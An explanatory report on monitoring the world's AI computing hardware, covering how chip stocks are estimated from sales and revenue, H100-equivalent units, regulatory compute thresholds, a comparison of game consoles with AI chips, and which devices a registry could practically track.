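# Monitoring the world's computing hardware: how feasible it is and which kinds of hardware can be tracked

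## What it means to monitor the world's computing

Compute monitoring is the effort to keep a reliable account of the world's computing hardware, chiefly so that governments can apply rules to artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means computing power. Governments care about it because developers build the most capable AI systems on many thousands of specialised chips working together, and chips, unlike software, are objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with electricity. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the European Union attaches legal duties to AI models partly according to how much computation went into them. Both policies work only if someone can find out what hardware exists and what people do with it. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About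 AI Development*, knew of no central record of the millions of existing AI chips, only of public estimates that were often very uncertain.

### Machines and calculations

People use "compute" in two senses. One is a stock: the machines that exist, each with a top speed. The other is a flow: the calculations those machines carry out over some period. Engineers count calculations in FLOP, or floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication on decimal numbers. They rate machines in FLOP/s, the number of such operations a machine can do each second. A simple product connects the two:

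calculations done = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds of running × share of top speed actually reached

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, illustrates both senses. It required companies to report large clusters, meaning groups of chips that work as a single system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes the order as covering any cluster in one data center with fast internal links and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, as well as any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster exactly at the first limit, running at full speed, would reach the second in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, so they would take two or three times as long. Someone who knows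 only the hardware can therefore tell that a training run of this size was possible in a given month, but not whether it took place.

A speed in FLOP/s is also hard to interpret without knowing the numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while AI work can use 16 or 8. Chips process shorter numbers faster. As a rule of thumb, a chip's rated speed doubles each time the length halves, so the same chip has several valid speed ratings. Sastry and colleagues prefer to speak of plain "operations" because AI training was already moving to lower precision and might one day stop using decimal numbers altogether. Adding up hardware from different makers requires choosing one precision or converting everything into a common unit. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's AI performance as a multiple of that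 of one H100, a data-center chip from the American firm Nvidia.

Developers use chips for two kinds of AI work, training and inference. In training, the chips process a vast body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single inference takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but popular services perform so many that inference uses most of the world's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of 90 percent for Amazon's cloud business and 60 percent of Google's machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021. Those figures predate the chatbot boom. The same chips can usually do both jobs, so the number of training runs can't be worked out from the number of chips.

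AI chips differ from other chips mainly in how their parts are arranged. The main processor in a laptop handles a few varied instructions at a time, each very quickly. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, repeats the same multiplications and additions on huge tables of numbers. An AI chip therefore has thousands of small arithmetic units side by side, fast memory close to them, and an interconnect, the links that carry data between chips working on the same task. The design grew out of the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip for drawing images on screens, which researchers began using for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Gaming cards and AI chips are still similar enough that someone has to define the boundary between them. Scher and Thiergart use the definition in US export rules, which considers a chip's total performance, its performance relative to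 its size, and whether its maker markets it for data centers. They add that US officials have already had to revise this definition once.

### Four questions

"Monitoring" covers at least four separate questions about this hardware:

1. How many machines exist?
2. Where are they?
3. Who controls them?
4. What are they running?

These questions get harder in roughly that order, because each answer depends on more people, who have less reason to give it. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than twenty facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so a count can start with the output of a few firms. Locating the chips is harder because they are small, valuable and easy to resell.

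Who controls a chip is even harder to track, because the owner is often not the user. Sastry and colleagues write that most AI development happens on rented chips that customers use over a network, and outside China most of the data centers fit for training large models belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An inspector at one of these data centers could match every chip's serial number to its owner without learning the name of any developer using the chips.

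An outsider needs information from inside the data center to learn what the chips are running, and customers regard much of that information as trade secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical proposals, repeats a finding by the RAND research institute that H100s already contain counters for operations performed, traffic between chips and power drawn. But a count of operations doesn't show whether they were used for training or inference, and a regulator would still need a reason to trust readings from someone else's machine.

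Proposals for a full monitoring system tend to cover the location, control and use of chips all at once. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, calls for a custody record for every high-performance AI chip, starting at the factory, that would cover its movements, its controller and its use. Scher and Thiergart propose a staged approach in which inspectors first locate the chips, then rule out sites that could not support a large training run, and then check what the remaining sites are doing. In their view, governments can rule out secret development only if they have accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips are being used for something else. However, a future chip with built-in, tamper-proof controls might run only under a licence from a regulator, who would then not need to know where it was. They thought secure versions of such chips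 were at least two years away.

### Who wants the answers, and how exact they must be

How accurate the answers must be depends on who is asking. Investors, economists and forecasters want totals and trends, so an estimate that is off by 20 percent is good enough for them. The compute behind notable AI models doubled about every six months from 2010 to the early 2020s, according to Sastry and colleagues. At that rate, a 20 percent error equals about seven weeks of growth.

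Officials who enforce export controls instead need to know when a particular server is not where its buyer promised to keep it, and they can do useful work without knowing the total. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tells Tavenner that preventing all smuggling is impossible and that the aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings. One estimate puts the number of advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 above 450,000, but the firm evidence consists of a little over ten known schemes, and nobody knows what share of the trade they represent. The true volume is twice the detected volume if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and ten times the detected volume if nine tenths does.

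Export enforcement has mostly been about where chips are, and it is now starting to cover who controls them. In November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use a tool that confirms which chips they hold and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company was also applying new Commerce Department rules on remote access, which means using chips in another place over a network. A Chinese developer who rents chips in a third country has not smuggled any, and even a perfect map of chip locations would not reveal the rental.

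Regulators who oversee large training runs care about the flow of calculations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be one that could pose "systemic risk", and its developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. Developers estimate the training compute themselves, either from the hardware, with a multiplication like the one above, or from the model's design. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, the estimate has to fall within a 30 percent margin of error. This margin is lenient but reasonable, because AI models differ in training compute by factors of ten and a hundred, so a 30 percent error misclassifies only those close to the threshold.

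A compute total can depend more on what is included than on the arithmetic, so two companies could perform identical calculations and correctly report different totals. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a developer has one model write a hundred training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all hundred counts. If the examples are publicly available, the developer need not count that compute. Compute used only to test the model is also excluded.

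There is also some doubt about how well the total indicates a model's capabilities. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, still consider training compute the best proxy available before release. But they find that the link has weakened, because developers now get better results by letting models compute for longer while answering and by training them on other models' output. They would use the threshold to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability, so a rough ranking is enough. This approach assumes that developers declare their training runs. Erben and colleagues treat the search for undeclared runs as a separate task from checking declared ones.

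An international limit on AI development would be by far the most demanding use of monitoring. Those being monitored may be governments with billions of dollars to spend on evasion, and even a small percentage error could hide a violation. Suppose inspectors had accounted for 99 percent of a hypothetical world stock of ten million H100-equivalents. The missing 1 percent would be 100,000 chips, which a market analyst could ignore but which Scher and Thiergart give as an example of the hardware for a large training run. The chips would not have to be in one place. The same run might be possible across twenty sites with 5,000 chips each, connected by long-distance links, perhaps at a cost 30 percent higher. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each site.

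The tolerance also shrinks over time. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that better training methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, and the inspectors in the example would have to account for 99.9 percent of the stock after two years to be as safe as they were at the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, accordingly suggests that governments could require reports on every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Its commentary describes supervising the majority of AI chips as feasible, but a majority could be far less than 99 percent. The commentary also acknowledges that showing that no country was running a secret project on undeclared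 chips would be a significant challenge.

### Why compute

In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, Dafoe (2018) listed five plausible inputs to AI progress (compute, talent, data, insight and money) but did not rank them. He asked whether anyone could measure these inputs, or find decent proxies for them, for each relevant company and country. Six years later, Sastry and colleagues ranked compute first as a point of control. In their judgement, compute is the only input that is detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain.

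Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide because of their size and power use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American homes, and the largest data centers cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. At the same power per chip, one of Scher and Thiergart's 5,000-chip sites needs between six and seven megawatts, which is much less conspicuous. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant. They also acknowledge that most large data centers hold ordinary servers, so finding one does not show whether it contains AI hardware.

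Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with algorithms, noting that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method. Excludability has more to do with control than with monitoring, but monitoring is easier because chips are physical objects that, unlike published algorithms, nobody can copy. Every chip that leaves a factory is in use, in storage, scrapped or missing, so the totals should add up, much as they do for nuclear material.

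Compute is quantifiable in that anyone with access to chips can count them and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which is fair for hardware in plain view but overstates how easily the calculations run on it can be checked. They also note that methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardized, and Scher and Thiergart, after reviewing the available techniques, conclude that verifying the absence of a large training run "appears difficult".

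The concentrated supply chain is probably the most useful of the four for counting chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on one Dutch company, ASML, for its most important machines. Sastry and colleagues say that this concentration could change. It also helps only with counting new chips, not with finding one that left the factory three years ago.

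None of the four properties reveals much about what the machines are running. Sastry and colleagues concede that the location and ownership of chips "can only tell a regulator so much" about their use, and propose that cloud companies identify their customers and report very large jobs. Their argument warrants some care because several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would affect. Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors call suspicion about this healthy in a summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*.

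*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points to a limit that better monitoring would not remove. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. Monitoring would not pick out a dangerous specialised system of that size from thousands of harmless projects, and more systems will fall into that range as chips and algorithms improve. The paper argues that this matters less if a government fears whichever models are the most capable at a given time, because those will probably go on needing conspicuous amounts of hardware for as long as extra compute brings extra ability. It matters more if the government fears a particular ability, because the hardware needed to reach it gets smaller and cheaper every year.

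## Counting the hardware that exists

Nobody can inspect every computer in the world, so researchers build world totals from sales records. For each type of device they multiply three numbers, and then they add up the results:

total capacity = sum over device types of (units sold × share still working × speed per unit)

The result is what the machines could do if all of them ran at top speed at once. The share of units still working affects this figure a lot when sales have been steady for many years, but hardly at all when sales triple every year, because most units are then new.

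Companies often publish their revenue but not the number of units they sold. Instead of counting devices, an analyst can then estimate the total computing speed sold by multiplying revenue by the speed that a dollar buys. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, describe both methods and remark that the choice usually depends on which records exist rather than on theory.

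### The 2007 inventory and the claim about consoles

People sometimes say that game consoles hold a quarter of the world's computing power, a claim that probably goes back to Hilbert and López (2011). Their paper, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, inventoried 60 analog and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007. For each kind of computer, they estimated how many existed in a given year and multiplied by performance, allowing for the lower speeds of machines bought in earlier years. They drew on more than 1,100 sources, including international databases, collectors' lists and manufacturers' specifications.

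Hilbert and López measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is any basic step a processor takes, such as moving a number or comparing two of them, whereas FLOP/s counts only arithmetic on decimals. *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight* (Leitl, 2011), a mailing-list post, reproduces much of the paper's text. There, Hilbert and López explain that they had to use MIPS because of the statistics available, and that their estimates for computation are less well founded than those for storage and communication.

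Hilbert and López's total for 2007 was 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second on "general-purpose" computers, whose users decide what to run. The table below breaks down this total. Its right-hand column weights each device by the hours people used it.

| Device | Share of installed capacity | Share weighted by hours of use |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 52% |
| Game consoles | 25% | 20% |
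| Mobile phones and handhelds | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 0% |

Consoles held about a quarter of general-purpose computing capacity, but general-purpose computers made up only 3 percent of the capacity in the inventory. The other 97 percent was in fixed-purpose chips, such as washing machine controllers and especially graphics chips. Consoles therefore held about 0.8 percent of everything Hilbert and López counted. Their share of all computing capacity was probably even lower, because Hilbert and López included only three groups of fixed-purpose chips and did not try to list them all.

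The figure is also hard to apply to AI because, for general-purpose computers, the inventory covers only the processors that users can direct and leaves out the specialised parts beside them. It therefore omits a console's graphics chip, which is the component that resembles an AI chip. The 25 percent describes the console's main processor, which is almost irrelevant to AI. The PlayStation 3, which had an unusually powerful main processor, went on sale shortly before the inventory ends, which may explain why the share was so high that year.

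Naik (2014), in unvetted research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeats the console shares correctly but swaps the figures for supercomputers and calculators. This must be a mistake, because machines with 0.03 percent of the capacity could not supply 4 percent of the use even if they ran all day.

### Checking a total against what people spent

Such a count goes out of date quickly, and the obvious way to update it is to assume that growth continued. Naik did this for early 2014, using Hilbert and López's finding that general-purpose capacity grew by about 60 percent a year and fixed-purpose capacity by about 85 percent. Naik's rough guess for all the world's computers running at full speed was between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP/s.

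Grace (2016), writing for the research group AI Impacts, tested that range by estimating what the hardware would have cost. She tripled the range to allow for two more years of growth and multiplied it by a price of about three dollars per billion FLOP/s, which gave between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion dollars. The world's total wealth was then about 250 trillion dollars, so computers would have made up between 40 and 4,000 percent of it.

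Grace concluded that the extrapolated estimate of the hardware was wrong. She instead used annual hardware spending of 300 billion to 1.5 trillion dollars to estimate a capacity of 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, at least twenty times less than the extrapolation. Her estimate implied that the world's capacity had grown by at most 25 percent a year since 2007, far more slowly than in the two decades before, and she could not say why. One possible explanation is that the 2007 figure for fixed-purpose chips was too high, though she found its implied cost of about a trillion dollars plausible.

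AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) also bases its estimate on spending. It covers GPUs of every kind and the TPUs that Google designs for its own AI work. For each year, the calculation multiplies the size of the GPU market in dollars by the FLOP/s a dollar bought and by the share of that year's GPUs that should still work. The sum over all years is 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range from 1.41 to 7.77 × 10^21.

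Most of that range comes from assumptions about the market and about how long GPUs last. The central estimate assumes they last six years on average, based on anecdotes. The low estimate uses three years, based on a study of GPUs in a supercomputer, and the high estimate assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still works. The market figures come from consulting firms whose full reports cost money, so AI Impacts could not determine exactly what the figures include. A free sample suggested that one firm counted integrated GPUs, the graphics circuits built into the main chip of most laptops. If the other firms did the same, the total includes many machines that nobody would consider using for AI.

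TPUs contribute less than 1 percent, so it hardly matters that their number is based on a single published figure, for one Google data center in Oklahoma. The calculation also adds TPU speeds at 16 bits to GPU speeds at 32 bits, which is acceptable only because the TPU share is so small. In December 2024 AI Impacts added a warning that the analysis had not separated typical from maximum performance and that its figures were probably maximums. The estimate is good for an order of magnitude, but a regulator couldn't use it to work out how much of the capacity is in AI chips.

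### How revenue becomes a count of AI chips

The most detailed public count of AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The institute gives the number of units of each chip and converts it to H100-equivalents by comparing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with an H100's. Nvidia's B200, for example, counts as 2.5 H100s, the older A100 as 0.32, and the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules on China, as 0.15.

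Nvidia doesn't publish regular unit sales, so Epoch AI works back from its accounts in four steps:

1. Take the revenue of Nvidia's data-center division and keep the part it reports as "compute", which is usually 80 to 85 percent. The rest is networking equipment.
2. Remove the few percent that come from software and cloud services.
3. Divide the remainder among chip models, mostly from what executives tell investors each quarter.
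4. Divide each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

Price is the least certain input when estimating the number of chips from revenue. Nvidia publishes no list price for the H100. Press and analyst reports range from about 20,000 to 40,000 dollars, and some don't make clear whether the price is for the chip alone or for its share of a complete server. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about 126 billion dollars from H100s and the similar H200s, which would be 4.2 million chips at 30,000 dollars each or 5 million at 25,000 dollars.

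Nvidia's shipment figures provide a check on the revenue model. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed in October 2025 that it had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation (Hopper) and 3 million of the next (Blackwell), excluding China. The model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI has not resolved the Blackwell gap of about 15 percent, but lists several possible reasons, such as assumed prices that are slightly too high. Replacing the model's figures with Huang's would raise the world total by only about 5 percent, because the model's higher Hopper count partly offsets its lower Blackwell count.

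There is less evidence for the other companies. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's payments from Broadcom's accounts, then divides them by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin, to get a chip count. For Amazon, Epoch AI relies mainly on one company disclosure about the Trainium2 chip, and for Huawei, on outside analysts' estimates.

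Epoch AI publishes the resulting table by chip and quarter. Adding up its rows gives about 18 million H100-equivalents by late 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents sold | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 million | 63% | Revenue and estimated prices |
| Google | 3.1 million | 17% | Broadcom's revenue and production costs |
| Amazon | 1.9 million | 10% | Company disclosure |
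| AMD | 1.0 million | 6% | Revenue and estimated prices |
| Huawei | 0.7 million | 4% | Analysts' estimates |

The width of the error ranges depends on the evidence available. For the B300, Nvidia's main product in the third quarter of 2025, the table gives 541,000 units with a 90 percent range of 461,000 to 638,000, which is about 15 percent below the estimate to 18 percent above it. For Google's newest TPU in the same quarter, the range is 24,000 to 78,000. Amazon's chips have no range, and Huawei's ranges are described in the notes as "relatively unprincipled". Since Nvidia makes up most of the total and its figures are the best supported, the world total is probably more accurate than most of the estimates for individual chips.

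The table leaves out some chips entirely. It begins in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others, covers only each designer's main AI chips, and ends with an incomplete quarter. It also doesn't subtract chips that have broken. That omission makes little difference here, though the length of a GPU's life mattered a lot to AI Impacts. More than 60 percent of the total dates from 2025, and if owners had scrapped every chip sold in 2022, the total would fall by less than 2 percent.

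Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling about every seven months. If that pace held after late 2025, the total a year later would be near 60 million, with a range of about 49 to 74 million. That spread of 25 million is larger than the whole 2025 total. Even a careful count of AI chips is therefore much less useful after a year.

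Estimates of this type can't repeat the mistake that Grace found, because they start from the money that customers paid. Their typical error is to infer too many or too few chips from a known sum.

### From chips to owners

Epoch AI also has to infer who owns the chips. It assigns all Google TPUs in the table to Google, all of Amazon's chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's to Chinese customers. Nvidia sells to many customers, often through server makers, so Epoch AI combines three kinds of evidence about them. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Financial analysts have estimated how that half divides among the companies. The companies also publish their total capital spending, which limits how many chips they could have bought.

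For 2025 this gives Microsoft about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, Meta about 13 percent, Amazon and Google about 9 percent each, and Oracle 7 to 8 percent. These figures are partly a matter of judgement, because most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025 and Epoch AI adjusted them by a percentage point or two to agree with what Nvidia had said.

These are shares of one company's sales. Applying them roughly to the table of chips changes the order. Google comes first, with more than a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity, because it has TPUs as well as Nvidia chips. Amazon has about 15 percent and Microsoft about 13 percent, not counting Microsoft's AMD chips. Chinese customers hold about 6 percent, counting Huawei's chips and the versions that Nvidia made for China. That figure leaves out A100s that Nvidia sold to China before the export controls, and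 smuggled chips, which Epoch AI does not explicitly model.

Nvidia's remaining customers, who account for close to half of its revenue, appear mostly under "Other". The institute has no full breakdown of this group, which is a problem for monitoring because a regulator could find the five giants without help and would need the data mainly to find the others.

### PlayStation 5s converted into H100s

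With a total for AI chips in hand, one can ask how the consoles compare today. Assume that 90 million PlayStation 5s are in working order, a round number close to what Sony has sold. Sony gives the console a peak speed of 10.28 TFLOP/s, or trillion FLOP/s, at 32-bit precision. Together they can do

90 million × 10.28 TFLOP/s = 925 million TFLOP/s, or about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 67 TFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing 925 million TFLOP/s by 67 gives 13.8 million H100s, not far below the world's stock of AI chips, which is 18 million H100-equivalents. So far, the claim about consoles looks sound.

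The console's graphics chip handles 16-bit numbers at twice its 32-bit rate, which raises the total for the 90 million consoles to 1.85 billion TFLOP/s. The H100 speeds up more, by a factor of nearly 15, to 989 TFLOP/s, so at 16-bit precision the consoles match only 1.9 million H100s.

The H100 gains so much because it contains two kinds of arithmetic circuits. The 67 TFLOP/s come from general circuits like those in a console. The 989 TFLOP/s come from "tensor cores", which multiply whole blocks of numbers in one operation and do little else. That suits neural networks, so AI developers use the tensor cores almost all the time. Even with 32-bit data, they can use a tensor-core mode that shortens each number before multiplying and reaches about 495 TFLOP/s. Measured against that speed, the consoles again equal 1.9 million H100s. The figure of 13.8 million is calculated correctly, but it compares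 consoles with only the H100's general circuits, which matter least for AI.

Epoch AI's total uses 8-bit speeds, so a fair comparison has to use them too. An H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. If a PlayStation 5 were twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, the consoles would still equal 1.9 million H100s. If it were no faster, they would equal 0.9 million. The consoles therefore had between 5 and 10 percent of the computing power of the AI chips sold by late 2025.

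Gaming graphics cards add more computing power than consoles do. Microsoft does not publish Xbox sales, so this estimate assumes 30 million current models, half of them the faster version at about 12 TFLOP/s and half the cheaper one at about 4. It also assumes 100 million gaming cards like Nvidia's RTX 4060, a mid-range card that reaches about 15 TFLOP/s at 32 bits and 60 at 16 bits. Both unit counts are guesses meant only to show the scale.

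| Hardware | In H100s at 32 bits | In H100s at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 90 million PlayStation 5s | 13.8 million | 1.9 million |
| 30 million current Xboxes | 3.6 million | 0.5 million |
| 100 million gaming cards | 22 million | 6 million |
| AI chips sold by late 2025 | Fewer than 18 million | About 18 million |

The consoles make up at least 30 percent of this hardware when it is measured at 32 bits, and about 9 percent at 16 bits. The AI chips have a smaller share at 32 bits because their makers have focused nearly all recent improvements on lower precision. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100s at 8 or 16 bits, but it is only slightly faster than an H100 at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Gaming cards lose less of their share than consoles do at 16 bits because recent cards also have tensor cores.

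Including older consoles would raise the first column more than the second. Sony sold over 100 million PlayStation 4s, each capable of 1.84 TFLOP/s. A hundred million of them equal almost 3 million H100s at 32 bits but only about 0.2 million at 16 bits, because the PlayStation 4 runs no faster with shorter numbers. The console has been on sale since 2013, so the estimate also depends on how many still work, and there is no good figure for that.

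The unit also affects how to read the AI Impacts estimate. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia and Google had sold or deployed about 400,000 H100-equivalents between the start of 2022 and March 2023. At 67 TFLOP/s each, those chips come to less than 1 percent of the GPU capacity that AI Impacts estimated for that spring, and at 989 TFLOP/s, about 10 percent. The second figure overstates their share because some of the other GPUs would also run faster at 16 bits.

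The comparison depends on the date nearly as much as on the unit. The table lists about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, counting only Nvidia and Google. Sony had by then sold some 50 million PlayStation 5s, equivalent to about 1 million H100s at 16-bit precision, or about two thirds of the AI chip total. Two years later the ratio was about a tenth. Sony had sold tens of millions more consoles, but the AI chip total had grown more than tenfold.

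### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed. The H200 counts as one H100, although it can hold larger models because it has 141 gigabytes of fast memory against the H100's 80. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100s, but it reads data from memory slightly faster than an H100 does, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can answer users' questions. About seven H20s make up one H100-equivalent, yet for some inference work they would be far more useful than one H100. A total in H100-equivalents therefore understates what China could do with the chips that Nvidia designed for it.

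The unit also doesn't account for how chips are connected. A thousand H100s joined by fast links in one building count the same as a thousand spread across a thousand different offices, although only the first group could train a large model efficiently. The distortion is moderate for AI chips, since most sit in data centers, but severe for consoles, which communicate over home internet connections.

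The choice of 8 bits will also become outdated. It suits current practice better than 32 bits, but newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers too, which the H100 can't do. The B200 and the B300 have the same rating in the table, although the B300 is about one and a half times as fast at 4 bits. If developers move to 4-bit arithmetic on a large scale, somebody will have to choose a new unit and recalculate the old totals. A record of how many chips of each model exist is therefore more useful than a total in H100-equivalents, because the counts can be converted into a new unit later and the total can't be broken down into models again.

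### Capacity and use

All the totals so far describe what the hardware could do. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more or better technology*, says the 2007 inventory measures capacity "as if all computers ran all the time". Popular Science's *All the Digital Data In the World Is Equivalent to One Human Brain* confused capacity with use when it reported that video game hardware accounted for "25 percent of the work" in 2007. Consoles had 25 percent of the general-purpose capacity but stood idle for most of the day.

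Hilbert and López made a partial correction by multiplying each device's capacity by the time people spent using it. By this measure, the world used only 6 to 9 percent of its general-purpose capacity. Their figures imply that the average console ran for one to two hours a day and the average server for about eight. These estimates still exaggerate real use, because computers seldom run at full speed while switched on. Hilbert and López had no data on processor load, and say their method therefore gives too much weight to devices such as phones, which are switched on but almost idle for long periods.

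The same correction lowers the estimate for today's consoles. If people play on their PlayStation 5s for two hours a day, the average capacity in use is one twelfth of the total, or about 160,000 H100s at 16 bits, and all of it is used to render games. AI chips in data centers run day and night. At a third of their rated speed, 18 million H100-equivalents would deliver as much computation as 6 million at full speed. However, Epoch AI counts chips when companies sell them, and some sit unused for months until their owner has a building and a power supply ready.

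## Deciding which kinds of hardware to track

A regulator deciding which devices to track needs to know whether someone could collect enough of them to do serious AI work, and how many people it would have to question to notice. The total computing power of all devices of one kind doesn't show either. Phones would rank near the top by that measure. Apple rates the AI circuits of the iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations per second. If these are 8-bit operations, 57 such phones equal one H100 on paper, and a billion would match all the AI chips sold by late 2025. But a registry of phones would be a poor idea, because nobody could gather a billion of them. The world's PlayStation 5s hold 5 to 10 percent as much computing power as the AI chips, but that total is no more useful.

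### A test for any device

The same six questions apply to every kind of hardware:

1. How fast is one unit at AI work? The answer determines how many units someone would have to collect.
2. How much memory does it have? An AI model with 400 billion weights fills 400 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Five H100s can just hold it, whereas it would take 25 PlayStation 5s or 50 phones.
3. How quickly can units exchange data? An H100 can trade 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours, counting both directions. The network port of a PlayStation 5 manages about a quarter of a gigabyte.
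4. Can owners run their own software on it?
5. How many owners are there?
6. How much would tracking cost, and how far would it intrude, for each H100-equivalent on record?

Speed, memory and the links between devices determine whether a group of them could work as an AI cluster. A device has to be adequate on all three, because its arithmetic circuits sit idle when data arrives too slowly. Software locks deserve less weight, since a manufacturer can add or remove them with an update and hackers sometimes break them.

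The right kind of record then depends on the number of owners and the cost of tracking. If a device is useful for AI and most of its owners are companies, a regulator can afford to record each unit. If it is useful in large groups but most owners have only one, the regulator can ignore those owners and watch for large orders. If even a large group would be of little use, the regulator should not track the device.

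The size at which a group of chips should concern a regulator depends on the regulator's purpose. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule about overseas data centers that serve companies from China and other restricted countries. As Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, suppliers of advanced GPUs now need a licence if they know that such a data center will give those companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The draft treaty on superintelligence would require reports on any cluster larger than 16 H100s.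 That threshold is almost fifty times lower, and far more kinds of hardware can reach it.

### Records per million H100-equivalents

The cost of a registry depends mostly on how many devices it takes to supply a given amount of computing power. This table uses the manufacturers' peak speeds at 8 bits, or at 16 bits where there is no reliable 8-bit figure. The RTX 4090 was Nvidia's fastest gaming card from 2022 until early 2025, and the PlayStation 5 Pro is a faster version of Sony's PlayStation 5, released in 2024.

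| Device | Memory per unit | Units that match 16 H100s | Records per million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 7 | 0.4 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 1 million |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 24 GB | 48 | 3 million |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 16 GB | 106 | 6.6 million |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 107 | 6.7 million |
| RTX 4060 gaming card | 8 GB | 264 | 16.5 million |
| PlayStation 5 | 16 GB | 770 | 48 million |
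| Laptop with a 40-trillion-operation AI processor | 16 GB or more | 790 | 49 million |

Tracking a million H100-equivalents takes records for 48 million PlayStation 5s or 400,000 B200s, a ratio of 120 to 1. If the PlayStation 5 runs no faster at 8-bit precision than at 16-bit, it takes records for 96 million consoles, and the ratio is 240 to 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that keeping an accurate record costs ten dollars per device each year. The console registry would then cost 480 million dollars a year and the B200 registry 4 million. If a tenth of the devices changed hands annually, officials would have to process about 13,000 console transfers a day, mostly private sales between people with no reason to report them. About 110 B200s would change hands each day, and a single sale between companies might include thousands of them.

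Cloud companies' chips and game consoles differ even more in the number of owners than in the number of devices. A cloud company with 100,000 chips can submit its inventory as one file, but 100,000 consoles belong to nearly as many households. If each console were recorded, the government would learn who owns one and roughly where they live.

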